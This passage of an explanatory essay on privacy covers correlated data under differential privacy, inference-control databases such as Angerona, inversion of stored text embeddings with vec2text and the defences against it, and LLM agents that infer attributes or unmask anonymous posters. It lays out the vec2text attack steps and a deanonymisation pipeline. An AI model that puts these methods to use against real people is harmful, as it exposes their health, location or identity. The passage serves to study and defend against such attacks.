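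The noise did affect some predictions in small areas. Kenny and colleagues repeated an analysis from a court case about school board elections in East Ramapo, New York, and simulated 10,000 ways of dividing the district. With the ordinary 2010 data, 6,774 of these maps had two wards in which most voters were Black or Hispanic. With the noisy data (ε = 12.2), 56% of those maps appeared to have only one. The researchers could not fully explain the bias, but they note that the system tends to introduce more error for people who belong to a minority in their own block. Reconstruction from the 2010 tables had exposed the same sort of people most clearly, so protecting them should make the data about them somewhat less accurate. That loss of accuracy still harms minority voters who rely on such evidence in court.

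### When other people's records give someone away

The link between smoking and cancer can be found in any large group of strangers. The smoking argument is less convincing for inferences that depend on a few people close to the person concerned, such as relatives or housemates.

An infection might be so contagious that either all six people in a house have it or none do. A reader thinks there is a 2% chance that they have it. A clinic then publishes the number infected, with enough noise for ε = 1. The published figure is 6 or more half the time if all six are infected, but only 0.12% of the time if none are. A figure of 6 or more therefore multiplies the odds of infection by about 400 and raises the reader's belief from 2% to 89%.

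One of the six, Maria, could refuse to let the clinic use her record. The count would then cover only her five housemates, and a reader who saw a figure of 5 or more would raise their estimate of her chance of being infected to 75%. The clinic has kept to differential privacy in both cases, since her record never changes the probability of any figure by a factor of more than 2.7, but that guarantee gives her little protection.

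In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) compare ε with ν, where e^ν is the largest factor by which a release can change a reader's odds about one person. If people's data are independent, the two are equal. If someone's identical twin is also in the database and their data always match, ν can be 2ε, and for n people with identical data it can be nε. When people's data are positively correlated, as they usually are with heredity and contagion, even the standard method of adding Laplace noise to a total reveals as much as any differentially private procedure can.

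Researchers disagree about whether to call this a flaw. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal report that they used data about friendships between users of Gowalla, a location-sharing network, to infer the users' locations from differentially private answers. They wrote that differential privacy assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, who developed the definition with Dwork, objected in the comments below their post that it makes no such assumption. He argued that it hides the data that come from a person and was never meant to hide everything that could be learned about that person from other data. He also asked whether someone who wants to keep their genes secret has a right to stop a relative from contributing to a genetic database.

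McSherry is right about the definition, which does not mention independence. Mittal answered that engineers apply differential privacy to social and genetic data without checking which of the two kinds of secret they need to protect, so users may not get the protection they expect. Maria's case supports him, because it would not reassure her to learn that her record made almost no difference to the clinic's figure.

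### What a stronger guarantee costs

The clinic could protect the whole house as if it were one person. For six people this means dividing ε by six, so the average error rises from 1 to 6. An error of that size makes the figure for one house useless but barely affects a city's total of 10,000 infections. A publisher can therefore protect correlated records with little loss of accuracy in large totals if the correlated groups are small and the publisher knows what they are.

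In an epidemic, both conditions may fail. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) points out that one contagious person can affect everyone's record. To see what a release would look like if it posed no risk to that person, we would then have to remove all the records, not just theirs. But a release that looks almost the same with or without the data can't be informative about it.

Pufferfish, a framework developed by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, requires the publisher to specify which facts are secret and what potential attackers might believe about the data, while differential privacy requires neither. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. As Machanavajjhala (2012) summarises it in *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without making assumptions about how the data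 arose and what an attacker already knows. Dwork's impossibility result leads to a similar conclusion, and Pufferfish at least makes the assumptions explicit.

Ghosh and Kleinberg calculate how much noise is needed under one such assumption, that the combined influence of everyone else's data on any one person's data, on a scale they define, is at most 1 − δ. Then ν is at most 2ε/δ, so a publisher can keep ν within a target by setting ε to δ/2 times the target. If the target is 1 and the combined influence is at most 0.8, then δ is 0.2 and ε has to be 0.1, which requires ten times as much noise as independent records would. As the combined influence approaches 1, the required noise grows without limit.

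The publisher also has to estimate these correlations, and small mistakes can have large effects. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) describe cases in which the possible change in a reader's beliefs rises gradually with ε up to a critical value, then rises sharply. Liu and colleagues' remedy adds noise according to how strongly records depend on one another, and they acknowledge that it assumes the database owner knows the exact strength of that dependence.

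None of these remedies would satisfy someone who also objects to inferences from broad patterns, as Han and Wang do in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. If Alice wants to keep her HIV status private and someone infers it accurately from noisy statistics, they regard her privacy as breached, even if her record is not in the data. The attack they analyse uses only the number of people who share Alice's known characteristics and the number of those who also have the sensitive condition. In one of their settings the true counts are 1,000 and 700. With ε = 1 and enough noise to protect a whole set of tables, the average error in each count is 25, so the attacker's estimate will usually be within a few percentage points of the true 70%. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the average error to 2,500, more than the size of the group. This stops the attacker, but it also stops a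 medical researcher from using the same ratio to learn how common the condition is.

Han and Wang conclude that differential privacy cannot provide both privacy and usefulness if inferences of this kind count as breaches. Bun and colleagues would accept the arithmetic but deny that such inferences are breaches. The dispute cannot be settled mathematically because it is about what people are entitled to keep private.

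Differential privacy has a practical advantage over Dalenius's rule and its successors because a publisher can prove compliance from the design of its own software, without knowing anything about its readers or how the people in the data are connected. The tradeoff is that it deliberately allows inference about people. Most of the North Carolina voters could not have prevented the predictions about them by staying out of the census, since their neighbours' answers and a list of surnames were enough to make those predictions.

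## Databases that refuse questions whose answers would reveal a secret

To enforce a rule about what users may know, a database has to estimate what each user already believes, work out what the next answer would add, and withhold the answer if the user would then know too much. Database researchers call this inference control. Unlike differential privacy, it requires a model of the user.

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*, the source of the limit on belief in Dana's case, describes Angerona, a working system by Marco Guarnieri, Srdjan Marinovic and David Basin. Each line of its policy gives a secret, the users who must not learn it, and a threshold that their belief in it must stay below. A line can apply to everyone except Carl, for example, and a threshold of 100% forbids only certainty. For each user, Angerona keeps a probability for every possible state of the database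 and updates these probabilities after each answer. It refuses any question that could bring the user's belief in a secret up to the threshold.

### Three questions about one family

The paper's example is a medical database shared by several researchers. All of them can see who smokes and who is related to whom, but each can see cancer diagnoses only for patients who joined their own study. The paper uses a deliberately simple model of lung cancer in which every patient has a 5% risk, plus 25 percentage points for smoking and 15 for each parent with cancer.

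Mallory, one of the researchers, wants to find out whether Carl has cancer, although he has not joined her study. Carl and his father, Bob, smoke, but his mother, Alice, does not. Suppose both parents have joined, and the policy requires Mallory's belief that Carl has cancer to stay below 50%. Before she asks anything, the model puts Alice's risk at 5% and Bob's at 30%.

| Alice has cancer | Bob has cancer | Probability of this combination | Carl's risk |
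|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.5% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 3.5% | 45% |
| No | Yes | 28.5% | 45% |
| No | No | 66.5% | 30% |

Weighting Carl's risk in each row by the row's probability gives 35.25%, which is Mallory's initial belief. She then asks three questions.

| Question | Belief about Carl if "yes" | Belief about Carl if "no" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Carl smoke? | 35.25% | Impossible | "Yes" |
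| Does Alice have cancer? | 49.5% | 34.5% | "Yes" |
| Does Bob have cancer? | 60% | 45% | Refusal |

The first answer changes nothing, because the model already assumes that Mallory knows who smokes. The second leaves only the top two rows of the first table. Bob's risk is still 30%, so Carl's is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%, just under the limit. A "yes" to the third question would take it to 60%, so Angerona refuses. (In the paper's own version, the parents' diagnoses are also secret, and Angerona refuses the second question too.)

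If Mallory had asked about Bob first, the system would have answered, then refused her question about Alice. The system tracks each account separately, so she could also ask about Alice while a colleague asks about Bob. Her belief would be 49.5% and the colleague's 45.75%, both within the policy, but they would reach 60% by sharing their answers.

Setting a low threshold can backfire. The guarantee covers only users who start below the threshold, since no database can prevent someone from believing what they already believed. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 30%, Mallory's initial 35.25% would already exceed it. Angerona would then stop checking her questions against this secret, and would tell her whether Carl has cancer unless another line of the policy prevented it.

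### When a refusal gives the answer away

A simpler system might look up Bob's diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If Bob is healthy, the system answers "no", because that lowers Mallory's belief about Carl to 45%. If Bob has cancer, the system refuses. Mallory can work this out, so she can infer from a refusal that Bob has cancer, which raises her belief about Carl to 60%, just as a "yes" would have.

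A refusal can reveal a secret even when no probabilities are involved. Suppose a payroll system refuses only questions whose answers would reveal someone's exact bonus. A manager has learned from it that three employees' bonuses total $15,000. She asks for the largest of the three and gets a refusal. The largest can't be less than $5,000. If it were more, the answer would not have revealed anyone's exact bonus, because she wouldn't know who received it. So the largest must be $5,000, and all three employees received the same amount.

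Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a general remedy in *Simulatable Auditing*. The system must decide whether to refuse a new question from that question, the earlier questions and the answers already given, without looking at the true answer. Users could then run the same procedure and predict every refusal, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. Angerona follows this principle by considering each answer that is still possible given what the user knows, and refusing if any of them would violate the policy. It therefore refuses Mallory's question about Bob whether or not he has cancer.

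However, the system withholds many harmless answers. In the model, Bob has a 70% chance of being healthy, so in 70% of such cases the true answer would have lowered Mallory's belief. After giving the total of three bonuses, the payroll system would have to refuse every request for the largest one, because an equal split is always possible.

### Limits on what a program can check

An inference control system has to work out what each answer implies, and in the most general case no program can do this reliably. In *Database Security*, a student's history of the field, Lesov (2008) reports that researchers had shown the general inference problem to be "unsolvable", citing a 1990 report by Bhavani Thuraisingham for MITRE, an American research organisation. The report's title, *Recursion Theoretic Properties of the Inference Problem*, refers to recursion theory, the study of what programs can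 compute, where a problem is unsolvable if no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

*On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* discusses two common kinds of database rule. A functional dependency means that one value determines another, as a patient's number determines their name. An inclusion dependency means that entries in one table must also appear in another. Suppose numbers determine names in a hospital's main patient table, and every pair of number and name in the heart clinic's table must also appear there. Then numbers determine names in the clinic's table too, although nobody wrote that rule down. This inference is easy, but no program can always decide whether a further dependency follows from an arbitrary finite list of these dependencies. A system that protects secrets may need to decide this, because a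 rule that nobody wrote down can also reveal a secret.

UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* calls the inference problem NP-complete, which is a weaker claim than unsolvability. An NP-complete problem is solvable, but every known method can take impractically long on large cases. Whether the inference problem is unsolvable or NP-complete depends on how rich a set of rules and questions the system has to handle. In either case, a system can still protect secrets by refusing to answer when it is unsure. The unsolvability result means only that no system can handle every case without sometimes revealing a secret or refusing unnecessarily.

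Angerona avoids the unsolvable case by assuming a finite database, but the computation can still be very large. Three patients have eight possible combinations of diagnoses, and 100,000 patients have 2^100,000. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore wrote a fast method for models in which no two facts are connected by more than one chain of influence. With 100,000 invented patients and 100 secrets, it checked a question in under 0.3 seconds, after less than two and a half minutes of preparation. The restriction is severe. If Carl had a sister in the database, two chains would connect him to her, one through each parent, and the fast method would no longer apply. A slower general method gives the same protection in such cases but is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

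The experiments measured speed and did not count refusals, but the researchers proved that Angerona never refuses a question if all its possible answers are safe according to the model. They contrast this with a system that treats every statistical link as certain. Under such a system, Mallory could see a patient's diagnosis only if the patient's relatives had also joined her study, even if the diagnosis revealed almost nothing about them.

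### Full deniability

A database can blank out entries in advance and answer every question from what remains, instead of judging each question. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, do this under a strict standard they call full deniability. A user who knows the rules the data obey must not be able to exclude any value of a secret entry that they couldn't have excluded with the whole table blank. For example, if staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty, a professor's visible pay of $200 reveals that a staff member's hidden pay is at most $200. Full deniability forbids this inference, which earlier methods would typically allow because they counted only exact reconstruction as a leak.

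Three people from the paper's example show how one secret leads to several blanks.

| Name | ZIP code | State | Role | Hours | Hourly pay | Weekly salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobby | 54231 | California | Faculty | 40 | $200 | $8,000 |
| Carrie | 53567 | California | Faculty | 40 | $200 | $8,000 |
| Danny | 54231 | California | Staff | 30 | $70 | $2,100 |

Suppose that people with the same role in the same state earn the same hourly pay, that a ZIP code determines the state, and that weekly salary is hours times hourly pay. Bobby wants to hide his hourly pay.

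1. The system blanks his hourly pay. But Carrie has the same role in the same state, so her pay reveals his.
2. The system blanks Bobby's state, so a reader can't tell whether the pay rule applies to the pair. But Danny has the same ZIP code and lives in California, so Bobby must live there too.
3. The system blanks Danny's ZIP code.
4. Bobby's weekly salary divided by his hours still gives $200, so the system blanks the salary as well.

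The system has now hidden three ordinary entries, one of them about someone else, to protect one secret. It keeps hiding entries until those left visible reveal nothing about the hidden ones. At each stage, it prefers entries whose removal breaks many chains of inference at once.

The researchers tested the method on an invented table of tax data for 10,000 people, with between 10 and 100 secret entries. The number of blanks grew in proportion to the number of secrets. Choosing the extra blanks at random hid 5.3 times as many entries as the method did. In a further test with 1,000 secrets, most queries on the tax-rate column still returned about 93% to 96% of the requested entries, much the same as when the system hid only the secrets. Most of the extra blanks were in three columns closely tied to the secrets, so a researcher who needed those columns would lose a larger share of entries.

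On these data, relaxing the standard only slightly reduced the number of entries the system hid. It hid almost as many when it allowed a reader to rule out half of the possible values, and about 15% fewer when it allowed them to rule out nine in ten.

Blanks can reveal information, just as refusals can. A user who knew that the system had blanked Danny's ZIP code to protect Bobby's state could conclude that the two men live in the same state. Pappachan and colleagues therefore assume that users can't tell which blanks are secrets and which were added to protect secrets. That may be unrealistic if one column holds salaries and another ZIP codes. A modified version of the system also blanks the salary in any row where it has blanked a ZIP code, and it hid up to 1.3 times as many entries as the original. Another version, used only for comparison, ignored the values when working out which entries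 might reveal a secret, and hid 1.4 times as many. That version resembles simulatable auditing, because blanks that don't depend on the values can't reveal them.

Full deniability is in one respect weaker than a threshold on belief, because it depends only on which values are possible and not on how likely they are. No rule in the cancer example makes Carl's diagnosis certain, so "yes" and "no" both remain possible whatever Mallory learns about his parents. Her belief could rise from 35.25% to 60% without violating full deniability.

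### When the user knows more than the model

Both methods protect a secret only if the system's model contains every pattern the user can exploit. Suppose the hospital's database also lists long-stay parking permits, and the model treats parking as unrelated to health. Mallory once worked at the front desk and knows that permits are six times as common among cancer patients as among other patients. After learning that Alice has cancer, she asks whether Carl has a permit.

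According to the model, either answer would leave her belief at 49.5%, so Angerona tells her that he has one. Her actual odds rise from 0.98 to 0.98 × 6 ≈ 5.9, a probability of about 85%. The system still records her belief as 49.5% and will use that figure to judge her later questions. She was so close to the threshold that a clue only 3% more common among cancer patients would have taken her past it.

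The hospital could add parking permits to the model. But a permit would raise the estimated risk from 30% to 72% even for a smoker with healthy parents, so Angerona would have to withhold whether any smoker with a secret diagnosis had a permit. Each regularity that the designers add to the model can increase the amount of ordinary data that the database has to withhold.

They may also miss side knowledge, like Mallory's from the front desk, and regularities that hold in only part of the data. UC Davis points out that job title may determine salary in the lower ranks, though it does not in general, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts. Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues also count side knowledge as part of the inference problem.

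Pappachan and colleagues left weak correlations out of their model because including them would have made everything in the database depend on everything else, and the system would have hidden too much. They tested the consequences with HoloClean, a program that repairs faulty tables by filling in missing values. When the system hid only the secret entries in the "state" column, HoloClean recovered all of them. When the system hid additional entries as well, at most 15% of HoloClean's guesses were right, compared with 3% to 10% for random guesses weighted by how common each state was. The method therefore largely stopped this attack, but HoloClean learns its correlations from the table itself, so the test provides little evidence about a user with other sources of knowledge.

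Guarnieri and colleagues say it is a strong assumption that the designers know what an attacker can do, and that finding this out is an open problem. They suggest that Angerona could keep any finite number of models of each user. That would stop Mallory only if one of the models included parking permits.

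## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Angerona has to model what Mallory knows because the hospital's permitted data give only indirect evidence of Carl's diagnosis. A secret can leak more simply if the permitted data include an unrecognised copy of it. Search indexes built from embeddings contain many such copies.

An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. GTR-base, a freely available model, produces 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An office assistant can therefore embed every document in advance, embed an employee's question when it arrives, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are most similar, even if they share few words with the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls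 as their directions diverge. A vector database stores the embeddings and can search them without the text. Outside companies often run these databases.

*Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 essay in The Gradient by the computer scientist Jack Morris, explains why storing embeddings looks safe. An engineer has customer documents that a privacy policy protects. The text never leaves the company, and the database holds rows of numbers that look random. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) points out that some organisations may even store only embeddings to comply with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. Dana's company might likewise lock or delete her doctor's letter and leave the search index unchanged.

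An embedding has plenty of room for a short text. Morris considers a text of 32 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or about 25 words. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at standard precision. The text needs at most about 480 bits if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The embedding could therefore preserve the text, though this doesn't prove that it does.

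### Guessing and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, first trained a language model to write out a passage from its embedding in one attempt, using 5 million Wikipedia passages. It usually got the topic and some of the words, but almost never the exact text. The embedding of a wrong guess was close to the target but not identical, and their method, vec2text, uses the difference to improve the guess:

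1. The first model guesses a text from the target embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced the target.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, its embedding, the target and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. In the strongest version, the program tries several corrections in each round and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

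One test sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German artist. The table shows what each guess said about him.

| Round | Similarity to target | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |

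The third guess has every fact right and is missing only a comma. The attacker can tell when to stop without seeing the original, because two different texts hardly ever have the same embedding. A similarity of exactly 1 therefore confirms the guess.

Most of the method's success comes from the feedback in steps 2 and 3. A simpler version that kept one guess per round recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds with feedback, and 4.2% without it. The first guess hardly matters, since starting from random tokens worked almost as well.

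Besides the stolen embedding, the attacker must be able to run the embedding model on their own texts, both to make the corrections and to produce training examples. This is usually easy because many organisations use the same few commercial models.

### How much text comes back

In 2023 the strongest version of vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an older OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts of about 81. Text recovered with errors can still reveal a secret. Morris and colleagues tested extracts from hospital notes, with invented names in place of the real ones, and recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names.

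Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94%. They used the original team's trained models, so this confirms the measurement but doesn't show that others could train equally good models. They also found that vec2text works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. The original team never released the model behind the 60.9% figure. On texts of the same length, about 32 tokens, a version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8%. Results on several collections of unfamiliar text were also well below the original results. The 128-token version did recover 36% of weak passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of strong ones. Passwords have little meaning for an embedding to represent, so embeddings evidently preserve some spelling too.

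Elaasar and Lopes trained new vec2text models on embeddings from two commercial models and GTR-base. Training for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a small company could manage. They then tested the attack on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization and any spaces at the start or end.

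| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that embeddings have become safer, because the same model, GTR-base, gave 92% in 2023 and gives 9.0% here on Wikipedia passages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one guess per round, and an attacker who allowed more of both would probably recover more text. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, which may have lowered the rates further, given what Seputis and colleagues found.

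The 47.4% figure is a recovery rate for health-related prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not for medical records. The prompts were selected by keywords such as "symptom", and many may follow stock patterns that are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes note that they did not measure how much a language model could have guessed without the embedding, or how often names and numbers were recovered correctly. They trained each model only once and give no margins of error, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

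### Page images and unfamiliar models

Some newer search systems embed a picture of each page instead of its text, storing about a thousand embeddings per page, one for each small square of the picture. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their embeddings, then used it to redraw 2,000 other pages from their embeddings alone. Text-recognition software found 47% of the original words in the redrawn pages, and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. Picking the training page with the most similar embeddings gave 23% and 15%. Without any embeddings, the generator produced 0.1% of the words, so general knowledge of documents does not explain the recovered text.

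In one statistical table that the researchers chose as an example, 59 of 60 figures were right. The remaining figure changed from 58 to −53, and nothing on the redrawn page marked it as wrong. Unlike a vec2text user, who can check for a similarity of 1, the researchers could not verify which parts of a redrawn page were correct.

The results also depended on the search system. On a second system, the attack recovered only 8% of the words, less than the 22% recovered by picking a similar training page. But when the researchers used the redrawn pages as search queries, this system ranked the original page first among 19,252 for 70% of the queries, compared with 98.4% on the first system. An attacker who already has a document, or a good guess at its wording, can skip the redrawing, embed the text and check whether the index contains a match.

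An attacker may not know which embedding model an organisation uses, but this is little protection if the model is public. Liu and colleagues identified the right model out of 13 in all 26,000 attempts, each time using the embeddings of a single page. A private model is a greater obstacle because vec2text needs access to the model to embed its own guesses. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. An attacker could use it to translate embeddings from a private model into those of a public one, then invert the result. In one test with 8,192 texts, 99% of the translated embeddings were closest to the embedding of the right text. However, the translations had an average similarity of 0.80 to the true embeddings. Vec2text's first guess about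 Nabo Gass scored 0.85 and had the wrong birth date and birthplace, so an attack through translation might recover the subject of a text but lose such details.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each number in an embedding. GTR-base scales its embeddings to length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of σ adds a random list whose length is about σ × √768, which determines how similar the noisy embedding is to the original:

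- σ = 0.01: the noise has length 0.28, and the similarity is about 0.96.
- σ = 0.1: the noise has length 2.8, and the similarity is about 0.34.

Morris and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2% but cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Search is affected less because it only has to rank documents, while vec2text relies on finer differences. For example, a guess about Gass with a similarity of 0.99 still had the wrong birth date. With noise of 0.1, search stopped working, and its score on a standard set of web search questions fell from 0.647 to zero. One sentence in their paper says that search still works with this much noise, but the detailed results contradict it.

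Even at 0.01, the protection is weaker than it looks, because the reconstruction score mainly rewards correct sequences of words. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports the overlap in single words, which, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.91 without a defence and 0.40 with noise across ten collections. A few correct words in the wrong order could still reveal a diagnosis. Morris and colleagues add that an attacker might do better by training on noisy embeddings.

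Rounding an embedding's numbers to 8 bits also introduces small errors and, unlike adding noise, needs no tuning. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding reduced search quality by at most 2% and lowered the reconstruction score (out of 100) from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another. As with noise, an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings.

Secret scaling multiplies every embedding by a number that only the data's owner knows. It leaves the search rankings unchanged but offers no real protection. For example, if an embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the secret number is 5, the database stores (3, 4), which has length 5. An attacker who divides (3, 4) by its length gets (0.6, 0.8) back without knowing the secret number.

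In Feng and colleagues' own defence, a language model writes questions that each document could answer, and the system stores embeddings of ten of these questions in place of the document's embedding. Someone who inverts one gets a question instead of the document. The average word overlap falls to 0.27, or 0.34 if the attacker knows about the defence and combines several questions. The index has to hold ten times as many embeddings, and the effect on search varies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search score rose from 0.24 to 0.28 on a collection of scientific claims but fell from 0.41 to 0.34 on a collection of arguments. The questions can also reveal private information. One of those for Dana's letter might be "When does Dana's chemotherapy end?", from which an attacker would learn that Dana is having chemotherapy.

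For page images, Liu and colleagues tried merging groups of similar embeddings. This kept about 98% to 99% of search quality and reduced word recovery to about 8%, but they did not try to work out where on the page the merged embeddings came from, so a better attack may exist. Storing the embeddings in random order does not reduce search quality, and it seemed to work as well as merging until the researchers trained a model to restore the order. The model could do this because each embedding still contains some information about its position. It raised the share of redrawn pages that led back to their originals from 4% to 94%.

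Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the access controls and retention periods that suit the source text. People entitled to read the text can search it as well as before, but others can no longer find it by searching. The organisation also has to remove a document's embeddings from the index and its backups when it deletes the document. Access limits don't protect against the company that hosts the database if it needs readable embeddings to run searches, so the most sensitive documents may have to stay out of hosted indexes.

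### A copy of the text, not an inference about the world

The staffing assistant infers from Dana's leave dates and cancelled trips that she is probably ill. Inverting the embedding of her doctor's letter requires no such inference, because the embedding model has re-encoded the letter, much as a translator might put it into another language. The Gradient essay cites the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a text cannot add information to it. Anything the embedding reveals about Dana was therefore already in the letter.

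A typing error shows the difference. Suppose the doctor meant to write "no sign of lymphoma" but left out "no". A successful inversion returns the letter with the error, and so the wrong diagnosis. Dana's leave dates are the same either way, because they depend on what happened in her life and not on what the doctor typed.

A dependence rule covers the embedding but not the leave dates, because only the embedding would change if the company blanked the letter and rebuilt the index. The census tables also depended on protected records, but each total combined many people's answers, and publishing totals was the purpose of the census. The embedding comes from one letter, and nobody intended to publish the letter's contents.

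An access rule that names only the medical folder doesn't cover the index or the calendar, but extending it to the index is much easier. The company knows which embeddings it computed from which files, so it can list the ones that came from the medical folder without guessing what a reader might deduce. The assistant could also still do its job without the letter's embedding, whereas it needs the calendars and leave dates.

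The distinction is less clear when an embedding has lost some detail and the attacker's model fills the gap with something plausible. In one hospital note, vec2text changed the surname Arntson to Arpson. If it had instead completed a partly lost diagnosis with the most common one in such notes, that diagnosis would be an inference from side knowledge, and it could be wrong about both the note's wording and the patient's condition.

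When the text can be recovered intact, the company's mistake was to attach the permission only to the file. When the indexing software computed the embedding, it made a second copy of the letter's contents without that permission. Giving each embedding the same permissions and deletion date as its source would have avoided this.

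## Language models that infer who wrote a text and what the writer is like

Giving an embedding the same permissions as its source text keeps out people who aren't allowed to read the text. But many texts, such as forum posts and published interviews, are open to anyone, and their authors rely on anonymity for protection. A reader may still infer facts that an author never stated (attribute inference) or identify the author (deanonymisation).

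### How one detail gives away a city

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, carried out the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from 5,814 comments on 520 public Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and were about 240 times faster.

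The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles themselves rather than asking the users for the true answers. The labelling took about 112 hours, and the researchers could look things up online and see which forum each comment came from. The models had only the comments. The 85% therefore measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which may sometimes have been wrong.

An invented comment in the paper shows how a small detail can reveal a writer's location. The writer complains about a nasty junction on the way to work and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right waits on the left side of the junction, which keeps the tram tracks clear. GPT-4 named Melbourne, which is known for hook turns.

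Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a forum's users live in Melbourne and that those users are 1,000 times as likely as the others to mention hook turns on their commute. By the same calculation as in Dana's case, a mention raises the probability that the writer lives in Melbourne from 1% to 91%. The writer may not realise that the phrase "hook turn" is unusual elsewhere.

### From a description to a name

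Attributes quickly narrow the search for a person. Suppose Melbourne has 5 million residents and the writer's other comments point to a woman (half of residents) aged 45 to 54 (one in ten) who works as a vet (one in 500) and keeps bees (one in 100). If these traits are independent, about five people fit, and another detail could leave only one.

Researchers have to decide how small such a group must be to count as a failure of anonymity. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation software, counts a person as identified if an attacker recovers a direct identifier, such as a name, or if the other details raise the estimated risk of identification above a threshold. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which adapts the test to Malaysia, sets the threshold at 20%, which is exceeded when fewer than five people fit those details.

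*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can identify the author of online posts by name. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing the user's name, account handles, links and anything else that directly identified them. It kept institutions, interests, demographic details and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary.

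The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did worse with people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, identifying nine of 36. The researchers suspect that many of these people wrote about ordinary software work without mentioning an employer or project that would set them apart.

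These users had all made their identities public, but the agent also identified some people who had not. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The team ran the agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research. It identified nine correctly, got two wrong, and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers had no answer key, so they judged the matches by hand, and they say the accuracy cannot be fully verified.

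### Finding one account among 89,000

An agent's success depends partly on its search engine. To measure what the language model contributes, Lermen and colleagues built a separate system that works without the web. It starts from a named person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

1. A language model condenses each account's posts into a short profile.
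2. The system embeds the profiles and fetches the 100 most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Language models compare these candidates with the LinkedIn profile and pick one or none.
4. The system attaches a confidence score to each match and reports only those above a chosen level.

Raising this level makes the reported matches more reliable, but the system finds fewer people. Recall is the share of findable people the system finds, and precision is the share of reported matches that are correct. The table gives the results for 987 LinkedIn profiles.

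| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

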